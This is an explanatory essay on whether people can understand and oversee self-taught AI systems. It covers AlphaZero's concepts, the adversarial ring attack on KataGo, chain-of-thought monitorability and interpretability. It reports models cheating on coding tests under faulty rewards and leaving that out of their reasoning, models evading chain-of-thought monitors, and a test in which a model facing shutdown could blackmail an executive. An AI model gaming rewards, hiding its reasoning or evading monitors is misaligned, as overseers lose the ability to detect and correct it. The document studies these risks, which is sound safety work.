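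The version that Schut, Tomašev and colleagues published in 2025 gives an example. White has a queen and rooks aimed at a weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook on h5. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 and starts regrouping on the other side of the board. This takes the pressure off the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The team found it hard to name such concepts without oversimplifying them, but roughly described this one as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board.

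Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, were taught AlphaZero's concepts by example. They tried to solve positions based on those concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and were then tested again. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often in the second test.

The study tested only four grandmasters. If each score had been equally likely to rise or fall by chance, all four would have risen one time in 16. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary. Its design also can't separate learning a concept from getting used to the kind of moves AlphaZero plays. A second group that studied ordinary strong moves would have helped to separate the two. The test measured agreement with AlphaZero and didn't measure whether the grandmasters went on to win more games.

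The first filter kept only concepts that another agent could learn from examples, so the grandmasters never saw the ones that are hardest to teach. The study is decent evidence that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but it doesn't show how many.

### What Go players learned

Go provides less direct evidence, but on a much larger scale. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of how AI has changed elite play, describes research by Choi and colleagues on the quality of individual moves in human games. Move quality had been fairly stable until 2017, when players got a free program based on the new methods. Quality then rose by about two percentage points in under two years, and younger players gained considerably more than older ones. Shin and colleagues compared these players with Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the program. The army players didn't improve significantly,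 so the program probably caused the change.

It is harder to tell whether players understood the new moves or memorised them. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports Shin and colleagues' argument that the programs have improved human reasoning and made players more inventive. The growth in new moves and the link Shin's group found between novelty and better decisions both fit that view. But a player who has memorised a good new opening will also make better decisions for a while.

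Players could learn from these programs by watching their moves, trying them and seeing who won, without having to read a network's activations. That is probably the easiest way to learn from a machine, but it depends on quick games with clear results. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* calls games a rare example of people taking up strategies that a machine discovered.

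### Networks that plan

Steven Byrnes's worry about correction depends on agents that plan, so it matters whether a network can learn to plan without anyone building planning in, and whether people can find that planning in the network. Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine modelled on AlphaZero, combines a network with a separate search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network with the search switched off. The network alone still plays at a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess.

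In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate with a rook on h4. A network could choose the knight move from a learned pattern alone, or by working out that the rook move follows. To find out which, the team used *activation patching*. They ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered position with a different right move. Then they reran the puzzle, replacing the activations for one square at one layer with those from the altered position. If the network's choice changes a lot, the replaced activations held information the choice depended on.

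Replacing the activations for the square of the *later* move, h4 in this example, had an unusually large effect. At the tenth layer, the average effect would cut the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The most important of the unrelated squares had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%. The team also found a component that often passed information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero, one of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. A probe could also read the player's best follow-up move with 92% accuracy.

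This is much stronger evidence than a probe alone, because Jenner and colleagues changed the network's internal state and its choice changed. The evidence applies to a narrow set of positions, though. The team started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of it didn't. Most involved a sacrifice, and the effects were smaller in puzzles without one. The team doesn't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

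Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, but that this varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles whose solution the network seems to find and then forget, and concludes that learned habits can override the look-ahead. When that happens, someone who had found the look-ahead and assumed that it decided the move would predict the wrong move.

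Leela's look-ahead is perhaps not very surprising, since training an AlphaZero-style network to match the results of a search rewards it for anticipating them. By contrast, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a *model-free* agent, meaning that its designers had given it no explicit model of what its actions would lead to and no search procedure. The agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can easily get them stuck.

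Bush and colleagues used probes to find concepts in an agent's activations that a planner would need, and watched plans form there. When they edited the plans, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. The agent seemed to search forwards from the start and backwards from the goal at once. It began to form plans at about the same point in training as it began to do better when given extra time to compute before acting.

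This partly supports Byrnes's view. Reward alone can produce a planner, as he expects, but people found the plan and could change it. They already knew what a Sokoban plan has to contain when they started looking.

### A losing pattern in Go

Researchers have also found that people can badly misjudge a system they seem to know well. KataGo is a superhuman Go program trained mainly by self-play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. That program learned to win by getting KataGo to form a group of stones in a ring. KataGo does not detect that the ring is in danger until it is too late to save it, and loses the whole group.

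The attack could beat KataGo even when KataGo examined up to ten million positions before each move. A machine found the weakness, and one of the researchers, a strong amateur player, then learned to exploit it without a computer's help and won convincingly against several superhuman programs. People had been studying these programs for years, and no one had predicted the weakness.

Elo ratings would not have revealed this weakness, because they come from games against opponents who play normally. A probe probably wouldn't have helped either. If researchers had used ordinary games to fit one for whether a group of stones is safe, it might have scored very well, since KataGo evaluates ordinary groups accurately and rings like this would hardly have appeared in the test.

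Once the attack was public, KataGo's developer tried to fix the program by training it on positions from such games. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that researchers then trained a new version of the attack against the KataGo of December 2023, and it won 65% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move. In February 2024 the developer added positions from that attack to the training. The researchers trained another version, which won 56% of its games against the KataGo of May 2024, even when KataGo used 65,536 steps of search per move.

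The win rates are lower than Wang and colleagues achieved against the undefended program, so the repairs helped. But each new attack still used a ring, with a different shape of stones inside it. These shapes make little difference to correct play, and people handle all of them easily. The training seems to have taught KataGo about particular rings without teaching it that rings in general can be captured, which any competent player knows. Byrnes's debugging loop had the best possible conditions here, because the developer knew exactly what the failure was and could produce as many examples as needed, but the developer still hadn't removed the failure.

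### Do different learners reach the same concepts?

If all capable learners arrive at roughly the same concepts, people have a good chance of understanding even a system that taught itself. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) is the best-known argument that capable learners do converge in this way. It proposes that pictures and text are both partial views of one underlying reality, and that as networks grow and learn from more varied data, those trained on pictures and those trained on text will come to represent that reality in the same way. The evidence is that the internal representations of vision and language models become more alike as the models become more capable.

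Part of that likeness may be an illusion. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that larger networks offer more room for chance similarities, so they could look more alike without having learned the same things. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) corrects for such effects and still finds that models agree on how things relate to one another, and that this agreement generally increases with a model's capacity. The agreement is much weaker under stricter measures that also compare distances. Two hand-drawn maps can differ in a similar way, showing the towns in the same arrangement but disagreeing about how far apart they are.

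Those comparisons mostly involve models that learned from pictures and text, much of it made by people. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly tested the idea on models that predict the results of actions, the kind an experience-trained agent would need. Systems that taught themselves games help fill this gap.

AlphaZero partly supports the hypothesis. It arrived at the usual chess piece values and many familiar concepts without seeing a human game, and a second training run developed them in much the same way. Human Go players seem to have been moving towards the programs' style on their own. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that, over 300 years of human games, players' moves increasingly matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. The agreement rose steeply after 2017, but by then players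 could copy the programs.

The agreement looks weaker where machines surpass people. Stockfish's measure of threats became harder to detect in AlphaZero's network as the network grew stronger. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar in another chess network, which plays at grandmaster strength but may not be self-taught. Human concepts could be read with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but with only 50–65% from its deeper ones.

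Networks that learn the same concepts can still behave differently. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points and compared its replies to the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. Two of the networks gave the reply known as the Berlin Defence a probability of around 90%, and the other two gave it less than 8%. In chess theory, the Berlin and its main alternative are about equally good, so the reward didn't favour either. The difference hardly matters in chess, but an agent at work might be able to earn the same reward in two ways, one of which people would object to. They couldn't predict which it would choose just from knowing that it has the usual concepts.

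The ring attack is the biggest problem for anyone who finds the hypothesis reassuring. It worked against several superhuman Go programs, so separately trained systems had developed a similar blind spot that people don't share.

### Away from the board

Much of this success depended on features of games that other work doesn't have. McGrath and colleagues had centuries of chess theory to draw on, much of it already written as code. Jenner and colleagues could look for the rook's future move on h4 because Leela's network keeps a separate set of activations for each square of the board. For an agent that runs a company, nobody has a complete list of the concepts to look for, or knows where in its network a plan to open a new office would be.

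Games also make it easy to check an interpretation. If a grandmaster doubts that a strange queen move is good, they can test it in minutes by having a strong engine play on from that position. When an agent makes a strange business decision, people may need years to learn whether it was right, and the agent's own evaluation is not an independent check.

Most importantly, everyone knew what goal these systems had, and no one had reason to suspect that AlphaZero was trying to do anything but win. The researchers found concepts and plans that served this known goal. They weren't looking for an unknown one, and the networks had never been in a situation where hiding a goal would have earned more reward. So these studies don't address Byrnes's main fear. The Go attack is still relevant, at least as a warning, because an open setting contains far more unusual situations than a Go board, and a failure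 there may do more harm than a lost game.

Researchers would need to go beyond games to settle whether people can learn what such systems discover. They could take an agent trained mainly by reward to do open-ended work, such as designing chemical experiments, and extract concepts that are missing from the human literature. They would teach these concepts to a randomly chosen half of a large group of specialists and give the other half ordinary training of the same length. The answer would be yes if the first half then predicted the agent's choices on new problems clearly better than the second half, including the mistakes that standard tests had missed. It would be no if the concepts extracted from one strong agent after another helped other AI systems but not people.

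## Whether written reasoning stays readable

Researchers had to search thousands of unlabelled numbers to find out what a chess network was planning, but a person or another AI can often just read a language model's chain of thought. OpenAI's monitoring depends heavily on reading this text, which works only while the reasoning that matters appears in it.

### Why models write things down

A language model produces text one token at a time. For each token, it passes numbers through a fixed series of layers, only once in the usual design. Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that researchers call the amount of thinking a model can do in one such step its *depth*, and that even the best models can't solve a complex problem in a single step. Instead, they write down an intermediate result, which becomes part of the input for the next step.

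Suppose a model has to multiply 47 by 86 and can't do it in one step. It can write that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and that 47 × 6 is 282, then read both numbers back and add them to get 4,042. A reader can see how it got the answer. A stronger model that can do the multiplication in one step may write only 4,042. So how much reasoning appears in the text depends on how hard the task is for that particular model.

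Multi-step reasoning that stays in the model's internal numbers is *opaque reasoning*, which some writers call neuralese.

RL that rewards only the final answer makes any chain of thought that leads to right answers more probable, whether or not a person could follow it. Models start out reasoning in human language because they learned it in pretraining, but a reward for right answers doesn't specifically encourage them to keep using it.

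### Legible, faithful and necessary

People who call a chain of thought readable may mean that it is *legible* (a person can follow the words) or *faithful* (the words reflect the computation that produced the answer). A separate question is whether the text is *necessary*, meaning that the model couldn't do the task without it.

A model that marks essays might write sensible paragraphs about argument and style even though it based the mark on the essay's length. That text is legible but not faithful. It also isn't necessary, since the model could have given the same mark without writing anything. If a model can't reach its answer without the written steps, at least some of those steps must contribute to the answer.

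Experiments support this. Emmons and colleagues gave models hints about the answers to questions. The models readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones, but when a hint was useful only after some calculation, they wrote the calculation out. Dhoot reports the same pattern in eleven models in *Where does hint following and concealment arise*. A monitor should therefore be best at catching misbehaviour that takes a lot of working out. This is reassuring if the most dangerous tasks are also hard, though later models may find the same tasks easy.

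### What the text has to contain

The OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability* defines *monitorability* as how well an observer can identify a particular aspect of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. A model can be easy to monitor for one kind of misbehaviour and hard to monitor for another.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, worked out a condition that the text must meet. Let $X$ be the prompt, $Z$ the chain of thought and $O$ the model's output. Their condition uses the mutual information between the text and the output:

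$$I(Z;O\mid X)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{p(O\mid X,Z)}{p(O\mid X)}\right]$$

The conditional mutual information between the chain of thought and the output, given the prompt, is how much the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who has already seen the prompt. The chain of thought can help a monitor only if this quantity is above zero. The proof assumes that the property being monitored, $Y$, depends only on the prompt and the output. If the chain of thought adds no information about the output beyond what the prompt gives, it can't add any about $Y$ either.

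A value above zero is not enough, as an invented example shows. A coding agent writes an honest program half the time and takes a shortcut that passes only the visible tests the other half. Independently of that choice, it uses Python half the time and Java half the time. The monitor has to detect whether the agent took the shortcut, and the prompt contains no clues.

| What the chain of thought reveals | Information about the output | Information about the shortcut | Accuracy of the best possible monitor |
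|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits | 50% |
| Only the programming language | 1 bit | 0 bits | 50% |
| 60% of the shortcuts, with no false mentions | 0.40 bits | 0.40 bits | 80% |
| Every shortcut, with no false mentions | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% |

When the text reveals only the programming language, a monitor can learn a good deal about the program from it but nothing about the cheating. So even a chain of thought that the model depends on may leave out the information a monitor needs.

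A real monitor will usually do worse than the best possible one, and Anwar and colleagues distinguish two reasons. The monitor may misinterpret what the text implies about the output, or it may interpret the output correctly but misjudge whether it counts as cheating. They expect the second error to be larger for current models.

Their assumption about $Y$ leaves out Byrnes's main worry, which is an agent with a bad goal that it is not yet acting on. Such an agent produces the same outputs as an agent with a good goal. Its goal is therefore not a property of the output, so we can't use the condition to determine whether the text would reveal it.

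### The early warnings

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model trained by RL without first being shown examples of reasoning. R1-Zero mixed languages within its chains of thought. For R1, the version built for general use, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. Mixing languages made the reasoning only slightly harder to read, because a translator could still follow it, but it showed that RL could move a model's reasoning away from ordinary writing.

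In July 2025, researchers from several competing laboratories published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The paper described reading a model's reasoning as a unique but imperfect opportunity for safety that might prove fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. According to Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), Pachocki co-wrote the paper, which also asked developers to measure and report monitorability.

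The first measurements were fairly encouraging. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reported that models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. Monitors that saw only actions and outputs did far worse than monitors that read the chain of thought.

In March 2026 OpenAI and academic colleagues published a study of whether models can deliberately change their written reasoning. Researchers call this ability *controllability*, and a low score is better for safety. A typical test asks a model to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, most of the models succeeded less than 10% of the time, though they could control their final answers much more often. GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR" but used it, noted the mistake in its reasoning, and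 then used the word four more times. RL on problems with checkable answers lowered controllability more than tenfold.

OpenAI also found that it had accidentally graded chains of thought in some RL runs for earlier models, which broke its own rule. It saw no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

Early in September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique called *recurrent depth*. Its source was one anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development. A model with recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer, runs some of its layers more than once before it produces each token. If a network had 100 layers and ran half of them twice, it would do as many layers of computation per token as an ordinary 150-layer network. Looping can make a smaller,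 cheaper model more capable, but it also lets the model do more reasoning without writing it down.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, it might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, was similarly alarmed. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reports that several specialists feared the precedent more than Astra itself. They expected other companies to copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, pointed out that investigators had relied on the agents' chains of thought to work out what happened in the Hugging Face attack.

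Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim infers that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning, because GPT-4 could do little in a single step. The inference seems fair, but depth limits only how many operations a model can do in sequence. Two models of equal depth can differ greatly in what they achieve with those operations, just as two chess players can when each has ten seconds to move.

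Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. According to Kahn, he and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. That nearly confirms the report, but the size of the effect on Astra is much less certain. Pachocki promised to share more about the architecture later.

OpenAI measured the decline in monitorability and reported it in Astra's system card, the safety report it published with the model. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary, quotes the results at length. OpenAI gave some monitors only the chain of thought, others only the actions, and others both. Astra's chains of thought contained less evidence of its misbehaviour than those of earlier models, partly because they were shorter. Monitorability barely changed on some tests but fell on others, including tests of destructive actions and questions about health.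 Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on its predecessor.

Controllability rose sharply with Astra. When its chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed instructions about how to reason 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed this 16.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. In some tests, Astra could also evade monitors that read only its chain of thought, but monitors that also saw its actions remained much more reliable.

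The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well Astra does mathematics without writing any reasoning, and rated the problems by how long they take a person. *Astra is hard to monitor* puts the result at about 30 minutes, compared with the 5 to 9 minutes it would have predicted from Astra's general ability. AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the result. It also had limited time and couldn't complete its tests of Astra as an agent. The 30-minute result is therefore not yet reliable, but it is a reason to test again.

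OpenAI wrote that if later models showed declines like this one, it would probably soon have much less confidence in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour with its current monitors. It is studying whether it can reverse the rise in controllability and looking at alternatives such as monitoring internal activity.

OpenAI also said that the results don't mean Astra routinely deceives people, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This would be more reassuring if Astra were as easy to monitor as Sol. If the monitor relied on the chain of thought and caught half as large a share of Astra's misbehaviour as of Sol's, Astra would produce half as many flags even if it misbehaved just as often.

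People also disagree about the cause. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher at the time, attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence rather than to the architecture or any direct training pressure on the chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that greater ability explains much of the decline but argues that the decline is too far from the previous trend for ability to explain all of it. The cause matters because a company can undo a design choice more easily than it can give up intelligence.

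### OpenAI's study of the causes

In November, OpenAI gave a fuller answer in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which looks at how the main stages of building a model affect two proxies for monitorability. The proxies are how much the model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control its reasoning (controllability). A model that needs no written reasoning for a task could do harm without writing any, and a model with good control over its reasoning might be able to leave out the incriminating parts. Neither proxy measures whether a model does these things.

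Pretraining affected the first proxy. Models whose base versions predicted text better (had lower perplexity) could do more without written reasoning. Some architecture changes had the same effect. The second proxy could rise with RL and with training on text written by other models. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up.

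This result seems to conflict with some of what OpenAI and its staff had said earlier in the year. In March, RL had appeared to make models much worse at controlling their reasoning. Both findings may be right, since the effect could depend on the model and the kind of RL, but the March result no longer supports a general expectation that more RL will help. Pachocki had also said in September that monitoring might get harder for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture. The November study found that architecture can matter too, which gives his critics some support, but it doesn't show that recurrence caused much of Astra's decline.

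OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect. Inc. Russia reports that in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors, and that the researchers don't treat control as proof of an intention to deceive. That is sensible, because a model that can avoid the word "chromosome" may just have become better at following odd instructions. Controllability looks more like an early warning of what a model could do than a measure of how often monitoring fails.

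Developers have some choice about how readable their models are, but the more readable option may cost more. Inc. Russia describes earlier OpenAI research in which a fairly small model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a stronger model with a short one. The small model was easier to monitor but needed more computing power. A company that answers millions of requests would have to pay for the extra text every day.

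The LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with what the finished model can do without written reasoning. In it, draganover asks all the leading laboratories to publish this relationship for their own models. If the correlation holds, perplexity, which Pachocki proposes to cap, also tracks the weakening of the main monitoring method. A cap would then make more sense as a way to protect monitoring than as a measure of everything a model can do. However, it would not catch gains from looping if looping lets a model do more unwritten reasoning at the same perplexity.

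The trend continued with the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying that this model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz thinks such monitoring has lost, or will soon lose, most of its value where it matters, but he adds that monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

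### When the reward is wrong

OpenAI's rule against grading chains of thought protects them from only one kind of damage. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained models with faulty rewards but left the reasoning ungraded. They gave three models three tasks and trained two versions of each, one with a reward that matched the instructions and one with a reward that contradicted them. In one task, for example, the prompt asked for an answer within a word limit, but the faulty reward went only to answers that exceeded it.

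Models broke the instructions in about 5% of cases on average with the correct reward, compared with 87% with the faulty one. They mostly still discussed the instructions in their chains of thought. For example, a model might reason about keeping its answer short and then write one three times too long. A monitor reading the reasoning flagged only 18% of the cases in which models cheated.

One task rewarded writing too much and another rewarded favouring one company's answers over another's, and a model can cheat in either way without working anything out. Dhoot's results suggest that a model can leave this kind of behaviour unmentioned. Cheating on the coding task was harder, because the faulty reward went to programs that passed some of the tests and failed others, but monitors did badly there too. This is a particular problem for systems that learn from experience, because developers can't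 expect every reward to match what they want over years of varied work.

Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy. They collected samples of a model's behaviour with the reward each had earned, asked a language model to guess what the reward was for, and put the best guess into the prompt during training. The models began to discuss the faulty reward openly, and monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points on average, depending on the measure. Nobody had to know in advance what was wrong with the reward. But the faults were simple enough for a language model to describe in a sentence or so, and subtler ones might be harder to guess.

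### Training models to be easier to monitor

Anwar and colleagues had also found in February that a model can learn to obscure its reasoning without any training pressure on the text. Because monitorability can get worse by accident, they thought developers might be able to improve it deliberately. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proposes an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output.

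The reward comes from the formula for mutual information. The model writes several chains of thought for the same prompt, each followed by an output. Suppose there are two, and the first output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought but only 0.2 after the other. The average is 0.5, so the reward for the first chain is $\log_2(0.8/0.5)$, or about 0.68 bits, before adjusting for the output's length. If the output were equally likely after either chain, the reward would be zero. The training concentrates on the least informative chains. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow from a given chain, to discourage it from inventing a private code.

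Anwar and colleagues tested this on models whose reasoning they had deliberately made worse. In one experiment, they trained a model to reason more briefly, which lowered its monitorability on difficult science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 on a scale from 0 to 4. The extra training recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss. The scores come from an AI judge that rated whether the reasoning was complete and easy to follow. Such a judge can assess legibility, but not whether the text is faithful to what happened inside the model.

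The other experiment is more convincing because hidden tests showed when the model had cheated. Anwar and colleagues started with a coding model that cheated in 86% of cases, and a monitor caught only 1.4% of the cheating. After the extra training, the model cheated in 27% of cases and the monitor caught 37% of the cheating, with few false alarms. Undetected cheating fell from about 85% of cases to about 17%. Most of that drop came from the model cheating less often.

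Rewarding a model for being easy to monitor might teach it only to look easy to monitor. The method uses no feedback from a monitor, so there is no particular monitor for the model to learn to fool, but Anwar and colleagues accept that no training objective can rule this problem out. They also had to start from models that already reasoned in human language. A system with no pretraining, like the one Ineffable Intelligence plans, might produce intermediate symbols that contain enough information about its next action to meet the mathematical condition perfectly but that people can't read.

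### What would settle it

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers publish how natural and how faithful their models' reasoning is, how much misbehaviour monitors detect, and how much the chain of thought adds to detection. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none discloses all of this. Constantin reports that under the EU's code of practice, developers file their reports on monitorability with the AI Office.

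In a decisive test, independent testers would plant faulty rewards in the RL training of several generations of models without telling the people who run the monitors. The tasks would take specialists days, and the testers would compare monitors that read the chain of thought with monitors that see only the actions. If reading the chain of thought helped as much with the newest model as with the oldest, including on faults that nobody had trained the monitors to find, then written reasoning would be staying readable in the way that matters for oversight. If a model could do days of harmful work and its chain of thought added nothing to what its actions showed, developers could no longer rely on reading it.

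## What interpretability shows beyond the written reasoning

When a model writes down less of its reasoning, developers can still try to read its activations, as researchers did with AlphaZero. This is harder with a language model, which deals with far more than chess, but it could also be more useful, because it might let developers find an agent's hidden goal before the agent acts on it.

### Finding the concepts

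Researchers first tried to interpret neurons one at a time. In image networks, they found some neurons that responded to wheels and others to cars. But most neurons in language models responded to many unrelated words and concepts, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recounts in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a pattern across several neurons, which researchers call *superposition*.

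Suppose a layer has only two neurons but has to represent dogs, taxes and the colour blue. It could use the activations (1, 0) for dogs, (−0.5, 0.87) for taxes and (−0.5, −0.87) for blue. The first neuron's activation is −0.5 for both taxes and blue, so it has no sensible label. The two activations together still identify the concept, as long as only one concept is present at a time.

To find such patterns, researchers train a *sparse autoencoder*, also known as a sparse dictionary. It rebuilds a layer's activations, $h$, from a large collection of patterns, $d_i$, using as few of them as possible at once. In a standard version, training minimises

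$$\Big\lVert h-\sum_i f_i d_i\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i,\qquad f_i\ge 0$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second pushes most of the strengths $f_i$ to zero. The resulting patterns are called *features*. The method doesn't need a list of concepts chosen beforehand, so people name the features afterwards, usually by looking at the texts that activate each one. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet and used another AI to help label them. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so 30 million would be at most about 3% of them.

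Researchers can also strengthen or weaken a feature and watch what the model does. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

### From a question to an answer

A *circuit* is a group of features that activate one another in the course of a computation. Amodei describes one that Anthropic traced for the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?":

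1. The word "Dallas" activates a feature for the city.
2. A "located within" circuit links that feature to one for Texas and activates it.
3. The Texas feature and a feature for "capital" together activate a feature for Austin.
4. The model answers "Austin".

Texas appears in neither the question nor the answer. The model might have simply memorised that Dallas and Austin go together, so researchers need to check that the middle step, Texas, affects the answer. They can do that by changing the step and seeing whether the answer changes.

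Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ran this kind of check at Anthropic. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and found a representation of "spider" in the middle layers. When they replaced it with the representation of "ant" and changed nothing else, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

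Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, so the model seems to have identified the animal before it computed the number of legs. If the pattern for "spider" just contained some of the pattern for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

### Concepts the model could put into words

Gurnee and colleagues found "spider" with a new method, the *Jacobian lens* or J-lens. It estimates which words the activations at one layer would make the model more likely to say, either immediately or later on:

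$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \text{scores}=W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ stands for the activations at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. The derivative measures how a small change in these activations would affect the final layer at token $t'$, which is either $t$ or a later token. The team averaged it over a thousand texts to capture the usual effect of such a change. The model's output table, $W_U$, then converts the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and researchers read the highest-scoring tokens.

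The lens can detect reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Claude Opus 4.5 can work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any intermediate steps, so someone monitoring the text would see only the answer, 49. The first intermediate result, 21, reached the top of the lens's list about 71% of the way through the network. The second, 42, reached the top at about 79%, and 49 did so only in the final layers.

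The paper's main claim is that these word-like representations act as a *global workspace*. The term comes from a theory of the brain in which many specialised processes run separately, and information becomes available to all of them, and to speech, only when it enters a shared workspace. To test the claim, the team split the activations for each concept into the part that the lens can express, which accounted for only 6–7% of the variation, and the rest. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and replaced one of the two parts with the same part for a different item. The new item appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the part that the lens can express, and in 5% when they swapped the rest.

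The result was similar for questions with an unspoken middle step. Swapping the part that the lens can express changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping the rest. That second figure fell to 6% when the team stopped the rest from feeding back into the workspace.

Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether a model has experiences. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, wrote an invited commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* For oversight, it matters more that the workspace is small and people can partly read it.

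### What stays outside the workspace

Much of the model's useful computation happens outside the workspace. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its workspace. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it continued in fluent Spanish. The model can also break lines at the right width without any number appearing in the lens, although a number appears if someone asks how long the line is.

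Suppressing the workspace more broadly produced similar results. The model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative, but its score on the two-step questions fell almost to zero. Its performance in mathematics fell much less when it could write out its working, so a model can apparently store in writing what it would otherwise have to keep in the workspace.

A plan that an agent is working out for the first time therefore has a good chance of showing up in the lens, but a well-practised habit may not. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a bad behaviour could become automatic if training reinforced it often enough. This is a particular concern with RL, which may reinforce the same behaviour over millions of attempts.

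### Explaining afterwards and predicting in advance

Researchers label a feature using texts that have already activated it, and they usually trace a circuit to explain an answer the model has already given. Interventions come closer to prediction. Before swapping the spider for an ant, researchers could predict that the answer should change to 6. But this was a prediction about a model they had altered, while a developer wants to know what the unaltered model will do next month.

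The lens can give a short warning of what a model will write. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", it showed "fight" before Sonnet 4.5 wrote the line ending in that word. Inferring intentions from the lens is less straightforward. In one test, the model learned from emails that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage", "threatening" and "murder". Yet the unaltered model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, so those words would have badly misled a forecaster who took them as evidence of what it would do.

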